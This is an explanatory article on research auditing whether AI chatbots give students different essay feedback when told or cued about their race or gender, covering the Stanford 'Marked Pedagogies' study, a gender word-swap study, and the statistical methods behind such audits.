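# Do AI chatbots answer students differently by race or gender? The research and its methods

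## The question and how researchers test it

Students and teachers use AI chatbots to comment on essays, grade work, explain mathematics and give college advice. Each chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text. Its reply can depend on anything in the text it receives, including signs of who the student is. Researchers have therefore begun to check whether a student's apparent race or gender changes the help they get.

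In *Marked Pedagogies*, Stanford researchers Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four language models student essays, such as an eighth-grader's essay on whether a school should require community service. They told the models to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would help the student revise. The models received the same essay text once with no information about the student, once with the added sentence "The student is Black / African American" and once with "The student is White."

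The score could still change, if the instructions ask for one. The comments could contain more or less praise, criticism of spelling instead of argument, or topics the student never raised, and their tone could be warmer. Some of these changes did occur. One comment under the Black label began "Your personal story is powerful!", while comments under the White label more often included requests for better evidence. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI and two Llama models from Meta. Sparks (2026) noted in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing* that newer models were already out when the results reached teachers.

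The prompt is all the text given to the model, including the instructions, the student's work and any facts about the student. A cue is anything in the prompt that signals race or gender. An explicit cue states the identity directly, while an implicit cue suggests it through a name, a dialect, a topic or an earlier conversation.

### How an audit works

An audit is an experiment in which researchers send a system inputs that differ only in a sign of identity and compare the outputs. The method is older than chatbots. Its best-known example is a study of hiring by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or a Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got about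 one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got about one for every 15. Because the names were random, the quality of the résumés could not explain the gap.

Researchers have since used this design to test language models in hiring, lending, medicine and now education. It works better with language models in one respect, because a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the previous one. A researcher can therefore send it the same essay under every label and compare the replies essay by essay. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and rely on averages.

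Most researchers in this field take real student essays from public collections and vary one cue while keeping the rest of the work the same. The Stanford team used 600 essays, half on community service and half on a supposed face on Mars. Varying a cue is harder when it is implicit than when it is an added sentence. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, built a list of 192 word pairs, such as "he" and "she", and swapped one for the other throughout each essay to change the apparent gender. Names are harder still because they may suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this using data on mothers' education and found little sign that class explained their result, but they cautioned that, strictly, they had measured the effect of how Black or White a name sounds. The same caution applies to every chatbot audit,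 since it measures the response to a cue.

Researchers also need to repeat prompts, for a reason that didn't arise in the résumé studies. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt sent twice produces two different replies. The size of this difference is the repeat-run variation, and researchers have to judge any difference between groups against it. Suppose a model gives an essay a 4 under one label and a 5 under another. If its score also varies between 4 and 5 when the prompt stays the same, that single pair of scores isn't evidence that the label mattered. Du and colleagues sent 300 essays a second time, unchanged, to measure this variation.

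A good audit also includes a control, which is the same prompt with no information about the student's identity. Without it, a researcher who finds more praise under the Black label than under the White label cannot tell whether the first label raised the praise or the second lowered it. The researcher would also miss any effect that all racial labels share.

Effect size is how large a difference is, which is separate from how sure researchers are that the difference is not due to chance. With enough replies, they can be nearly certain of a gap too small for any student to notice. So it helps to put effect sizes in familiar units. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, calculated that a White name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience.

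When there is no real difference, about one comparison in twenty will still appear to show one at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so someone who makes 36 comparisons should expect about two false alarms. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which Vohra and Ravikiran announced 36 comparisons in advance and varied only the applicant's name. None of the 36 showed a statistically significant difference after the correction. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them affected the results about as much as the names did.

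Finally, each result describes one model on one date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months, asking models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. All the models tested favored these founders throughout, so an old audit can still show the direction of a bias after its size has changed. Bias in essay feedback may not be as persistent as this bias in investment decisions.

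Models differ partly because of how companies make them. Companies first train a model to predict a very large body of text. They then shape how it behaves towards users in a stage called post-training, often by reinforcement learning (rewarding some replies over others). A company can change its post-training from one release to the next, which can change how the model responds to a cue.

### How a student's identity reaches the tool

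It is fair to object that hardly any teacher types "The student is Black" into a chatbot. The Hechinger Report, a news outlet that covers education, made this point about the Stanford study. But there are several other ways in:

- A teacher may describe the student for some other purpose, for instance to get a lesson plan that suits a particular child, and mention language background, a disability or family circumstances along the way.
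- Schools can connect an AI tool to the software that holds their records. Tan and colleagues point out that these systems contain demographic details, past achievement and learning needs, which the tool may then receive without the teacher having typed anything.
- A chatbot may have a stored user name or a memory of earlier conversations. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, imitated this by placing a line of "memory" before each question, giving the user's name as Tyrone, for example. In other tests they put a whole previous conversation there.
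- Dialect is a cue too. The same researchers changed "I have had" to "I done had", a form from African American English, though not every Black American speaks that dialect and some of its speakers are not Black.
- Students write about their lives. The essays that Du and colleagues used are full of mothers, fathers, girls and boys, and earlier research they cite found that students often choose examples that fit their own gender.

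In the Stanford study, names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than stated race.

There are good figures on how much teachers and students use AI, but much weaker ones on what they tell it. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the share of US teachers using AI at work was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The share held steady over the following year, Langreo wrote that November in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*. A Gallup survey found nearly the same share, 59%, for the last school year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

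Feedback is a small part of teachers' use of AI. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which covered 545 US teachers in April and May, 62% had used AI for their work, but only 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, or roughly one teacher in eleven overall. The American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) describes a school district where 94% of educators used AI in some way, but grading and feedback were among the less common uses. Other estimates are higher. Du and colleagues cite a US survey in which one teacher in four had used AI to assess student work. Feedback is also one of the main uses among the middle and high school teachers in Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, though that study covers only heavy users of one product. The true share of teachers is probably between about a tenth and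 a quarter, depending on what counts as assessing.

Other tasks give a teacher more reason to describe a student. Of the teachers in the Ipsos survey who used AI, 40% had made custom learning plans with it and 41% had used it to write reports or communicate with parents. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* puts the UK figure for school reports at 39%. A teacher can hardly write a school report without saying something about the child, and even a first name or a pronoun is a cue. However, Ipsos did not ask teachers what they typed, so these figures don't show how often teachers include cues.

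Students are the larger group. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, which found that 54% of US teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork and 35% had used one to edit something they wrote. The share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to RAND figures in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026).

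Implicit cues are likely to be far more common than explicit ones. Whenever someone pastes in an essay, the prompt includes the student's wording and choice of subject. A stored name or memory matters mostly when students use their own chatbot accounts. Student records matter where a school has bought a tool connected to them. In the Ipsos survey, 44% of teachers had AI software from their school and 21% said the school provided it for students, but the survey did not establish how much of that software can access student records.

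Stated race is probably the rarest cue, but teachers have little guidance on whether to include it. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Malek Ash and Senseman report that 58% of US teachers surveyed in February and March 2026 received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Some make their own rules. One fifth-grade teacher told Sparks that she leaves out context about specific students and gives the tool her own grading criteria and a goal for the assignment, such as getting from three sentences to five.

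### Different, worse and harmful

People who discuss these experiments often treat three questions as one: whether the replies differ, whether one group's replies are worse, and whether this harms students.

An audit answers the first question directly. The second requires a standard for a good reply, which is not always obvious. Tonneau and colleagues asked for advice on salaries, law and health. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender, so any gap between groups counts as bias. They distinguish bias from personalization, where a model adapts to what it knows about a user. Essay feedback is harder to judge because good teachers adapt their comments to the student.

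Two patterns from research on human teachers are useful for studying chatbot feedback. Positive feedback bias means giving members of a group more praise than others get for the same work. Feedback withholding means giving members of a group less of the criticism they could use to improve. The two can occur together or separately. Extra praise might even be welcome if students still get full criticism, but praise in place of criticism leaves them with less to work on. That is why the head of the National Writing Project told The Hechinger Report that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

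Her worry concerns the third question, which an audit cannot settle because no student takes part in one. The model's reply may do no harm, since a teacher may rewrite the comments or a student may ignore them. The teacher may be a weak safeguard, though, as Du and colleagues cite research in which teachers tended to pass on AI feedback with few changes. To show harm, researchers would still have to follow real students and look at what they learned, how they revised or whether they lost confidence.

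### Audits and comparisons of real students

Some researchers compare the results that real students of different groups get from an AI system, instead of using invented labels. The Hechinger Report has covered one such study, in which Asian American students lost more points than others when AI graded their essays. This is a different kind of evidence from a test with invented labels, because the students wrote different essays.

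Bertrand and Mullainathan explained that, in hiring, two workers who look alike in a survey may look different to an employer, who sees things the researcher does not. A gap between groups might come from those things. A researcher studying a language model can see the whole prompt, but the essays in it still differ in length, vocabulary, structure and argument, and it is very hard to tell which difference affected the score. Researchers can narrow this down by comparing the AI's score with a human grader's score for the same essay, but they then depend on the human grader being fair.

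Audits have the opposite weakness. Suppose a model marks down a phrase that is common in one community and clear to readers. Changing the name on the essay will never reveal this, because the essay loses the same points under either name. A comparison of real students could detect it, as could an audit that varied the dialect. So a model can pass a name audit and still give one group lower scores than its work deserves. It can also produce a gap between real groups without responding to identity at all.

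## Essay feedback when the model is told the student's race or gender

The main experiment on stated race and gender in essay feedback is the Stanford study by Tan and colleagues. Its essays, all by eighth graders, came from PERSUADE, a public collection of student writing. The community service essays were letters to a principal, an assignment that invites personal experience. For the Mars essays, students had to write as a NASA scientist and use evidence from an article to show that the "face" on Mars is a natural landform.

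The control prompt contained the assignment, the essay, and a request for comments on particular passages that would "best address the student's needs to help them revise their work." Each of the other prompts added one sentence about the student. The race sentences included "The student is Hispanic / Latino" and "The student is Asian," in addition to those for Black and White students. The gender sentences were "The student is female" and "The student is male." Six more sentences described the student as a high or low achiever, as motivated or unmotivated, as an English learner, or as having a learning disability. No prompt combined two descriptions, so there are no separate results for Black girls, for example.

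Each model therefore commented on each essay 13 times, for a total of 31,200 sets of comments. But each model received each exact prompt only once, so the study can't show how much a model's comments vary when the same prompt is repeated. This has little effect on averages over 600 essays, but it rules out conclusions about any single essay. The two Llama models were Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers consulted the companies' documentation in September 2025, so the test probably ran around then.

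### Counting words

Tan and colleagues counted the words in the comments and looked for those that became more or less common when the label changed, because researchers can't subtract one comment from another as they can with grades.

The Stanford team adapted this approach from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The title refers to the linguistic idea of markedness. English plurals usually add an ending to the singular, so the plural is "marked" and the singular is the default. American writers often treat race the same way, mentioning it when a person is Black but not when a person is White. *Marked Personas* therefore compared each group's descriptions with those of White people and of men. The Stanford team did the same with feedback,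 comparing what Black, Hispanic and Asian students received with what White students received, and what female students received with what male students received.

An advantage of this approach is that researchers don't have to list the stereotypes in advance. When Cheng and colleagues checked their descriptions against an existing list of stereotypes about Black people, they found only the items that sound favorable or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic," so a search for insults would have found nothing.

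The statistic behind the word lists comes from *Fightin' Words* (2008), a political science paper in which Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn looked for the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. They showed that subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's puts very common words such as "the" and "to" at the top, because their rates vary most in absolute terms. Dividing one rate by the other favors rare words instead. In speeches on abortion, the odds that a Republican used a form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, but the odds for "April", a less informative word, were 7.4 times a Democrat's. Monroe and colleagues therefore divided each difference by a measure of its uncertainty.

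As an invented example, suppose a word occurs 90 times in 40,000 words of feedback under one label and 40 times in the same amount under another.

1. Add some imaginary counts to both sides. The two sets together use the word 130 times in 80,000, so 4,000 imaginary words at the same rate would include it 6.5 times. The totals become 96.5 uses in 44,000 words and 46.5 uses in 44,000. Statisticians call these imaginary counts a Dirichlet prior. They pull the two rates slightly together, and they prevent an infinite ratio when a word is missing from one side.
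2. Work out the odds on each side, meaning uses of this word divided by uses of all other words. They are 96.5 / 43,903.5 and 46.5 / 43,953.5. The first is 2.08 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 2.08 is about 0.73. This is the log-odds ratio. It would be zero if the rates were equal, and it has the same size whichever side comes first.
3. Estimate its variance, which is about 1/96.5 + 1/46.5, or 0.032. The square root of that is 0.18, the standard error.
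4. Divide 0.73 by 0.18 to get the z-score, which is about 4.1 before rounding the steps.

In symbols, let y be the uses of the word and n the total words on each side, and let a and A be the imaginary uses and imaginary total:

log-odds ratio = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

variance ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

z = log-odds ratio / √variance

The usual threshold for statistical significance is a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, so 4.1 is strong evidence. The same ratio with a tenth of the data (9 uses against 4) gives a z-score of only 1.3, which falls short of the threshold. But a high z-score doesn't mean a large effect size. A very common word that occurs 4,000 times under one label and 3,800 times under the other passes the threshold, although the difference is only about 5%.

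Tan and colleagues ran this calculation separately for each model and kept words that passed the threshold and occurred at least 30 times. They removed very common words and words from the assignments, such as "alien" and "principal," and merged near-synonyms. From the words that passed for more than one model, they took the 20 with the highest z-scores. Requiring agreement between models helps screen out chance results when hundreds of words are tested. If chance errors in the four models are independent, a word with no real difference would pass in the same direction in two or more models less than 1% of the time.

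Finally, the researchers read the words in context and sorted them by whether they concerned the topic of a comment, a judgment of the writing or how the student was addressed. They discussed the sorting until they agreed, so there is no measure of how often independent readers would have sorted the words the same way.

### What changed under each label

When the models were told a student was Black, words that became more common in their feedback included "experience," "perspective," "powerful," "excellent," "systemic" and "stereotype." GPT-3.5-turbo told one student to consider how community service could empower "you and your peers as young Black leaders." A comment from the larger Llama model mentioned "your understanding of systemic thinking."

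The list for students described as **Hispanic** combines words about culture ("family," "background," "respect") with words about language ("English," "vocabulary," "verb"). The larger Llama model wrote, "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar." In feedback on an essay about the hill on Mars, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote that "your perspective and cultural background may shape how you view this discovery."

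When the model was told the student was Asian, the words "culture," "respect," "academic" and "education" became more common in its feedback. GPT-4o advised one student to capitalize the word "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail."

When the student was labeled **White**, the feedback used the words "evidence," "claim," "support" and "specific" more often than it did with the other three racial labels. It also discouraged writing in the first person more often. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo advised focusing on "factual evidence to support your claim instead of personal opinion."

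When told the student was female, the models used more first-person pronouns and used "love," "appreciate," "wonderful" and "empathy" more often. GPT-3.5-turbo suggested that a student explain how service could "specifically benefit girls like us," as if the model were a girl too. When told the student was male, the models commented more on evidence, data and detail, such as GPT-4o's "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article."

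These quotations show what the researchers mean by a stereotype, but they aren't matched pairs. The comment praising a Black student's "personal story" must respond to an essay that contains one, which is more likely among the community service letters than the Mars essays. Several of the White and male examples mention "the article," so they come from the Mars essays. The two kinds of comment therefore differ partly because the assignments differ. The word counts don't have this problem because the researchers paired every label with the same 600 essays.

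Tan and colleagues conclude that the models gave Black, Hispanic, Asian and female students more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. Their word lists support this better for some groups than for others. The lists support both claims for Black students, whose feedback used "great," "excellent" and "powerful" more often than feedback for White students and "unclear," "evidence" and "specific" less often. The list for Hispanic students contains hardly any words of praise. "Good" was more common for White students than for Black students, and for boys than for girls, so the praise may have differed in warmth as much as in amount. The researchers interpreted the words and did not count how many comments contained praise.

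The conclusion about language ability has a similar weakness. The study reports that feedback assumed limited English for Black students as well as for Hispanic and Asian students and English learners. But "spelling," "grammar," "correct" and "formal" were all less common in feedback for Black students than for White students, and "polished" is the only word on the list for Black students that clearly suggests limited English.

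More generally, it is hard to tell what a word implies about a student. Of the 20 words that most distinguish White students' feedback from Black students', 11 are also among the 20 that most distinguish feedback to low achievers from feedback to high achievers. They include "should," "try," "avoid," "unclear," "spelling" and "grammar." The researchers interpret these words as disapproval when the feedback is to low achievers, but they interpret the feedback to White students as treating them as competent writers. "Consider" is also hard to interpret. It is typical of feedback to high achievers, where the researchers think it signals that the student has a choice, but it is also the word that most distinguishes girls' feedback from boys'.

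Even so, the models probably gave more critical and more directive feedback when the student was labeled White than when the student was labeled Black, on both mechanics and argument. The word lists can't show whether this feedback was better, because that depends on what the criticism was.

### How large the changes were

To measure the size of the differences, Tan and colleagues used a measure they call concentration. They took the 20 words that marked feedback to, for example, Black students and calculated the percentage of words in a set of comments that came from that list, again leaving out very common words and words from the assignment. They then estimated how much each label raised or lowered that percentage compared with the control, adjusting for the essay's score, the real student's characteristics, the assignment and the model.

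| Word list | Share with no label | Change under the matching label (points) | Change under the comparison label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.04% | +1.87 | +0.35 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.71% | +2.01 | +0.31 (White) |
| Asian | 2.45% | +1.44 | +0.32 (White) |
| Female | 6.08% | +0.58 | −0.35 (male) |
| English learner | 4.91% | +3.83 | no comparison label |
| Learning disability | 3.26% | +3.33 | no comparison label |
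| Unmotivated | 5.80% | +4.26 | +0.96 (motivated) |
| Low achievement | 10.61% | +2.37 | −4.25 (high achievement) |

With the Black label, the share of listed words rose 180%, from about 1 in every 100 counted words to about 3. The percentage is large because the starting share was so low, but the change in a single comment is small. If each comment contains ten counted words, the Black label adds about one listed word for every five comments, and the female label adds about one for every 17. The Hechinger Report also wrote that the differences might be hard to notice in any one piece of feedback.

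The gender effect is much weaker than the race effects. The listed words' share of the feedback was 0.58 points higher for girls than for the control and 0.35 points lower for boys, a gap of 0.93 points on a base of 6. The base is high because the list includes ordinary words of advice such as "consider," "may" and "instead" as well as "love" and "empathy," so these figures don't show how much of the gap is emotional language.

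Labels about ability and motivation changed the feedback more, in percentage points, than labels about identity. When the prompt described an English learner, the models concentrated on spelling, vocabulary and verb tenses, and used "argument," "evidence" and "reasoning" less. Feedback for a student with a learning disability had simpler words and more encouragement, and "let's," "easier" and "shorter" were among its most distinctive words. GPT-4o told one such student, "Great start to your argument!" and suggested splitting a sentence. Students described as unmotivated got enthusiasm ("I love this example!"), while those described as motivated got more advice about clarity and structure. Some tailoring is reasonable, because a learning need is relevant to teaching in a way that race is not. But an English learner may already write correct English and need help with the argument.

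The table also shows that the control feedback, written with no description of the student, was by this measure closer to what low achievers got than to what high achievers got, so it isn't a neutral standard. More than a tenth of its counted words came from the low-achievement list. Describing the student as a high achiever changed this share by 4.25 points, while describing the student as a low achiever changed it by only 2.37. Mei Tan, the lead author, told The Hechinger Report that the default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

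### How much of the rise is built in

These figures are somewhat circular because the researchers chose the 20 words for being common in the feedback for Black students, then measured how common they were in that same feedback. Any word that was common there by chance was more likely to be chosen, and it then raised the score. Some increase would therefore appear even if the label had no effect. The usual remedy is to choose the words from half of the essays and count them in the other half. Cheng and colleagues took a similar precaution with their descriptions of imaginary people. They trained a program on 80% of the texts to recognize which group each one described, then tested it on the remaining 20%, where it was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5.

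The built-in part is probably a modest share of the race effects, because there were 600 essays under each label and the words had to pass in more than one model, which would rarely happen by chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis with smaller samples, about 90% of the top 20 words were statistically significant by 300 essays, and all were by 600. But the exact effect sizes, such as 1.87 points, are probably somewhat too high.

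The result for the White label is the most convincing on this point. The researchers selected words that were rarer under the White label than under the Black one, which should have lowered the White figure, but it still rose by 0.35 points. Mentioning any race, even White, therefore seems to prompt the models to write a little more about identity. This effect is visible only in comparison with the control, because comparing the Black and White labels shows only the 1.52-point gap between them.

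The circularity also affects Tan and colleagues' finding that the effects of labels were often about ten times as large as those of the student's real characteristics or of the essay itself. In an article for The Learning Agency, *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, Tan (2026) wrote that the effects can outweigh the quality of the writing. But the study measured how often the feedback used certain words, which were chosen because their frequency changed with the labels. Words chosen because their frequency differed between feedback on good and weak essays might well give the opposite result.

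Tan also wrote that the models apply these patterns "wholesale, across every student who shares a label," but averages can't show that. The share of listed words could rise from 1% to 3% because every set of comments changed slightly, or because a few changed a lot and the rest didn't change. The difference matters because a teacher might overlook a slight change in every set but would probably notice an occasional remark about "young Black leaders."

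### Names alone, and other assignments

A further test by Tan and colleagues avoids the circularity. They replaced the descriptive sentence with a student name associated with a race and gender, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. They then looked for the words they had already chosen in this new feedback, which they had not used to choose them. Feedback for students with Black names contained more words from the Black list. Feedback for students whose names were not White or not male also contained slightly more words from the learning disability and unmotivated lists. This is less expected and more troubling, since a name doesn't indicate whether a student has a learning disability or is unmotivated.

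These effects were smaller and noisier than those of stated labels. That must be partly because a name is a weaker cue, since a model may not link it to a race at all. It may also be partly because fresh feedback has no built-in rise. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The name test is closer to ordinary use than the test of stated race.

The assignment matters too. Tan and colleagues listed the top words separately for the community service letters and the Mars essays. For the labels about learning needs, achievement and motivation, the two lists shared 63% to 72% of their words. For race and gender, they shared only 24% to 38%, or roughly five to eight words in 20. The researchers note that they counted only exact matches and that many of the other words were near-synonyms, so the themes may differ less between assignments than the words do. That is plausible, but it relies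 on their own reading of the lists.

The low overlap makes sense if the models connect a student's identity with the essay's topic. "Peers" and "responsibility" fit more easily into a letter about community service than into an essay about a rock formation. If so, a third assignment, such as a lab report or a poem, would produce different words again, and perhaps fewer of them. Both of the tested assignments were persuasive essays for the same grade, so we don't yet know whether the pattern extends to other kinds of writing or other grades.

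### An instruction that invites tailoring

The control prompt is a request for feedback that will "best address the student's needs." When a single fact about the student comes next, a natural interpretation is that it is relevant to those needs. The rise in identity-related words under the White label fits this explanation, because it suggests that the models were trying to use whatever information they were given.

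So the experiment measures what models do when someone appears to ask them to adapt to a student's race. It doesn't measure how they would respond if race appeared in a school record and the instructions said to comment only on the argument. Researchers could easily compare the two by sending the same labels with a prompt that doesn't mention the student's needs, or with one that says to disregard personal details.

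This limits the finding but doesn't invalidate it. Companies sell feedback tools on the promise of personalization, as Tan and colleagues note, so instructions like this one may well be common in real products. Being told to meet a student's needs also doesn't justify assuming that a Hispanic student needs help with English. The researchers write that adapting to a student may be better than "pedagogical 'blindness,'" provided that the company makes its approach explicit and is accountable for it. Lena Phalen, a co-author, told Sparks that teachers have a discernment that language models lack, so educators need to know what "personalization" means in practice when a model does it.

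### Words are not quality

The study's most serious claim is that some students get less of the criticism they could use, but word frequencies are weak evidence for this. The log-odds ratio compares each word's share of all the words, and that share can fall even if no criticism is removed. Suppose a 20-word comment asks for better evidence and uses the word "evidence" once, which is 5% of the comment. If the model adds ten words of praise and changes nothing else, the share falls to 3.3%. The analysis would then show less talk of evidence, even though the student got the same criticism.

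There is no count of comments that ask for a substantial revision under each label and in the control. Concentration can't replace that count because it covers only the words that a group saw *more* often. For race, there is also no comparable estimate of whether the Black label reduced talk of evidence or the White label increased it. A reduction would mean that Black students were denied feedback they would otherwise have received, while an increase would mean that White students got something extra. These are different faults, though the practical remedy might be the same.

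A later study from the same group, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a count could work. It used a language model to sort whole comments by the type of revision they called for, such as fixing an error, adding detail, connecting two ideas or judging whether a passage succeeds, and by their manner (praise, criticism or question). In a sample of 100 comments, the model's labels matched human ones 96% of the time for type of revision and 92% for manner. Applying this method to feedback with and without racial labels would directly test whether the labels lead to extra praise or missing criticism.

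Describing the feedback doesn't show whether it is accurate or how much students learn from it. A comment recommending better evidence can be about the wrong part of the essay, and students may learn more from one clear correction than from five ambitious suggestions.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models, such as ChatGPT 5.5, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the three that Sparks named in June. Tan and colleagues doubt that larger or better models will solve the problem, citing research in which harmful portrayals of groups persisted across several generations of models. Their doubt is reasonable, but the newer models' essay feedback would still need to be tested.

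Du and colleagues provide the closest evidence, though only on gender. They told six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the essay's author was male or female, and only the GPT and Llama models responded measurably. All four models in the Stanford study belong to those two families, so its results may not carry over to models from other companies.

Tan, Nam and colleagues did use newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they told the models nothing about the student and asked only for comments to help the student revise. They compared the results with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers. Averaged over the six models, 73% of the models' comments asked for mechanical fixes, compared with 48% of the teachers', and 56% supplied a direct correction, compared with 25%. Newer models therefore still correct by default, as Tan described older models doing,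 but it is unknown whether a racial label still changes this.

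## Essay feedback when gendered words in the essay are swapped

Du and colleagues tested whether gendered words in an essay, such as "mother" or "he," change the feedback it gets. They chose 600 essays containing such words from AES 2.0, a public collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by students. Gendered words made up only 0.84% of the text, or two to three words in a 300-word essay.

The researchers changed male words to female ones in half of the essays and female words to male ones in the other half. For example, a woman fixing her hair in a driverless car became a man fixing his hair. They checked the replacements by hand for grammar and sense. The prompt included no information about the essay's author.

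In a second experiment, the researchers left the essays unchanged and described the student writer in the prompt. One version described the writer as John from an all-boys school, another as Emily from an all-girls school, and a third as Alex from a mixed school, using the pronoun "their."

The study tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Llama-3-8B from Meta, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, a smaller model trained to imitate R1. GPT-5 mini came out in August 2025, so the tests were probably run later that year.

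### Turning feedback into numbers

The researchers measured how much whole pieces of feedback differed in meaning, rather than counting words. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, an embedding model that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two arrows:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

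Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. If there were only two dimensions, two pieces of feedback at (4, 3) and (3, 4) would give a · b = 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, and each arrow would have length 5. Dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives 0.96, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles.

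The researchers also measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the arrows' tips and found the same pattern. This adds little confirmation, because OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, so either distance between two texts can be calculated from the other.

A permutation test shows what distance to expect by chance. It starts with the average distance between a model's 300 replies to the essays with their original male words and its 300 replies to the swapped versions. All 600 replies are then mixed and divided at random into two new sets of 300, and the average distance is calculated again. Du and colleagues repeated this shuffle 5,000 times for each comparison. If the swap made no difference, the real average should be similar to the shuffled ones. If fewer than five of the 5,000 shuffled averages are as far from their mean as the real one, the p-value is below 0.001.

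They ran the same test on the 300 male-word essays they had sent twice unchanged, to see how large a gap arises just from variation between runs.

### Results by model

The table shows the real average distance minus the mean of the shuffled averages. Effect sizes are in brackets, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | Author stated as male or female | Same essays sent again |
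|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0094 (0.26) | −0.0002 | 0.0070 (0.20) | −0.0002 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0091 (0.28) | −0.0013 | 0.0164 (0.62) | −0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0084 (0.29) | −0.0001 | −0.0001 (0.00) | 0.0000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.0076 (0.28) | −0.0002 | −0.0001 (0.00) | −0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0107 (0.29) | −0.0003 | −0.0002 (0.00) | 0.0002 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0075 (0.27) | −0.0003 | 0.0295 (1.19) | 0.0003 |

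Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in every model (p < 0.001), while the reverse swap had no significant effect on cosine distance in any of them. Stating the author's gender affected the feedback only in the two GPT models and Llama, but in GPT-4o mini and Llama it had a larger effect than the word swap.

The swap shifts are far larger than the gaps for re-sent essays, so repeat-run variation can't easily explain them. They are still small, adding only about 4% to 6% to the average distance between the two sets of replies to the re-sent essays, which was between 0.15 and 0.21 depending on the model. The test is also so sensitive that three of the six re-sent comparisons passed the usual significance threshold even though the essays had not changed.

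These figures don't seem to fit the study's formula, which compares the two replies to each essay. Shuffling breaks up those pairs, so feedback on an essay about Venus may be compared with feedback on an essay about cars, and the average distance should rise a lot. For the re-sent essays, it hardly changed. The figures make more sense if every reply in one set of feedback was compared with every reply in the other. If so, the feedback did shift on average, but we don't know how that shift compares with how much the feedback on a single essay varies when the same essay is sent again.

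### Why the two directions differ

Du and colleagues interpret the difference between the two directions as a sign of bias and link it to research in which models treat the masculine as the default.

However, the direction of the swap can't be the cause. A model is given one version of an essay at a time, with nothing to indicate which one the student wrote, and the distance between the "he" version and the "she" version is the same whichever came first. The difference must therefore come from the essays, which were not the same in the two halves of the sample.

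An assignment about the Seagoing Cowboys, who looked after livestock on relief ships after the Second World War, shows how this could happen. The swap turned them into "Seagoing Cowgirls," and GPT-4o mini told the student, "I can see that you're passionate about the Seagoing Cowgirls." The new word changes the feedback's embedding even if the advice is the same. Feedback on the driverless car essay, by contrast, doesn't need to mention the woman's hair. If many of the male-word essays were about the cowboys, this repetition could explain much of the asymmetry. Stereotypes could also contribute, since a female cowboy is more unusual than a man who fixes his hair.

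Researchers could separate these explanations by writing a male and a female version of each neutral essay. They could also replace the gendered words in the feedback with neutral ones before measuring distances.

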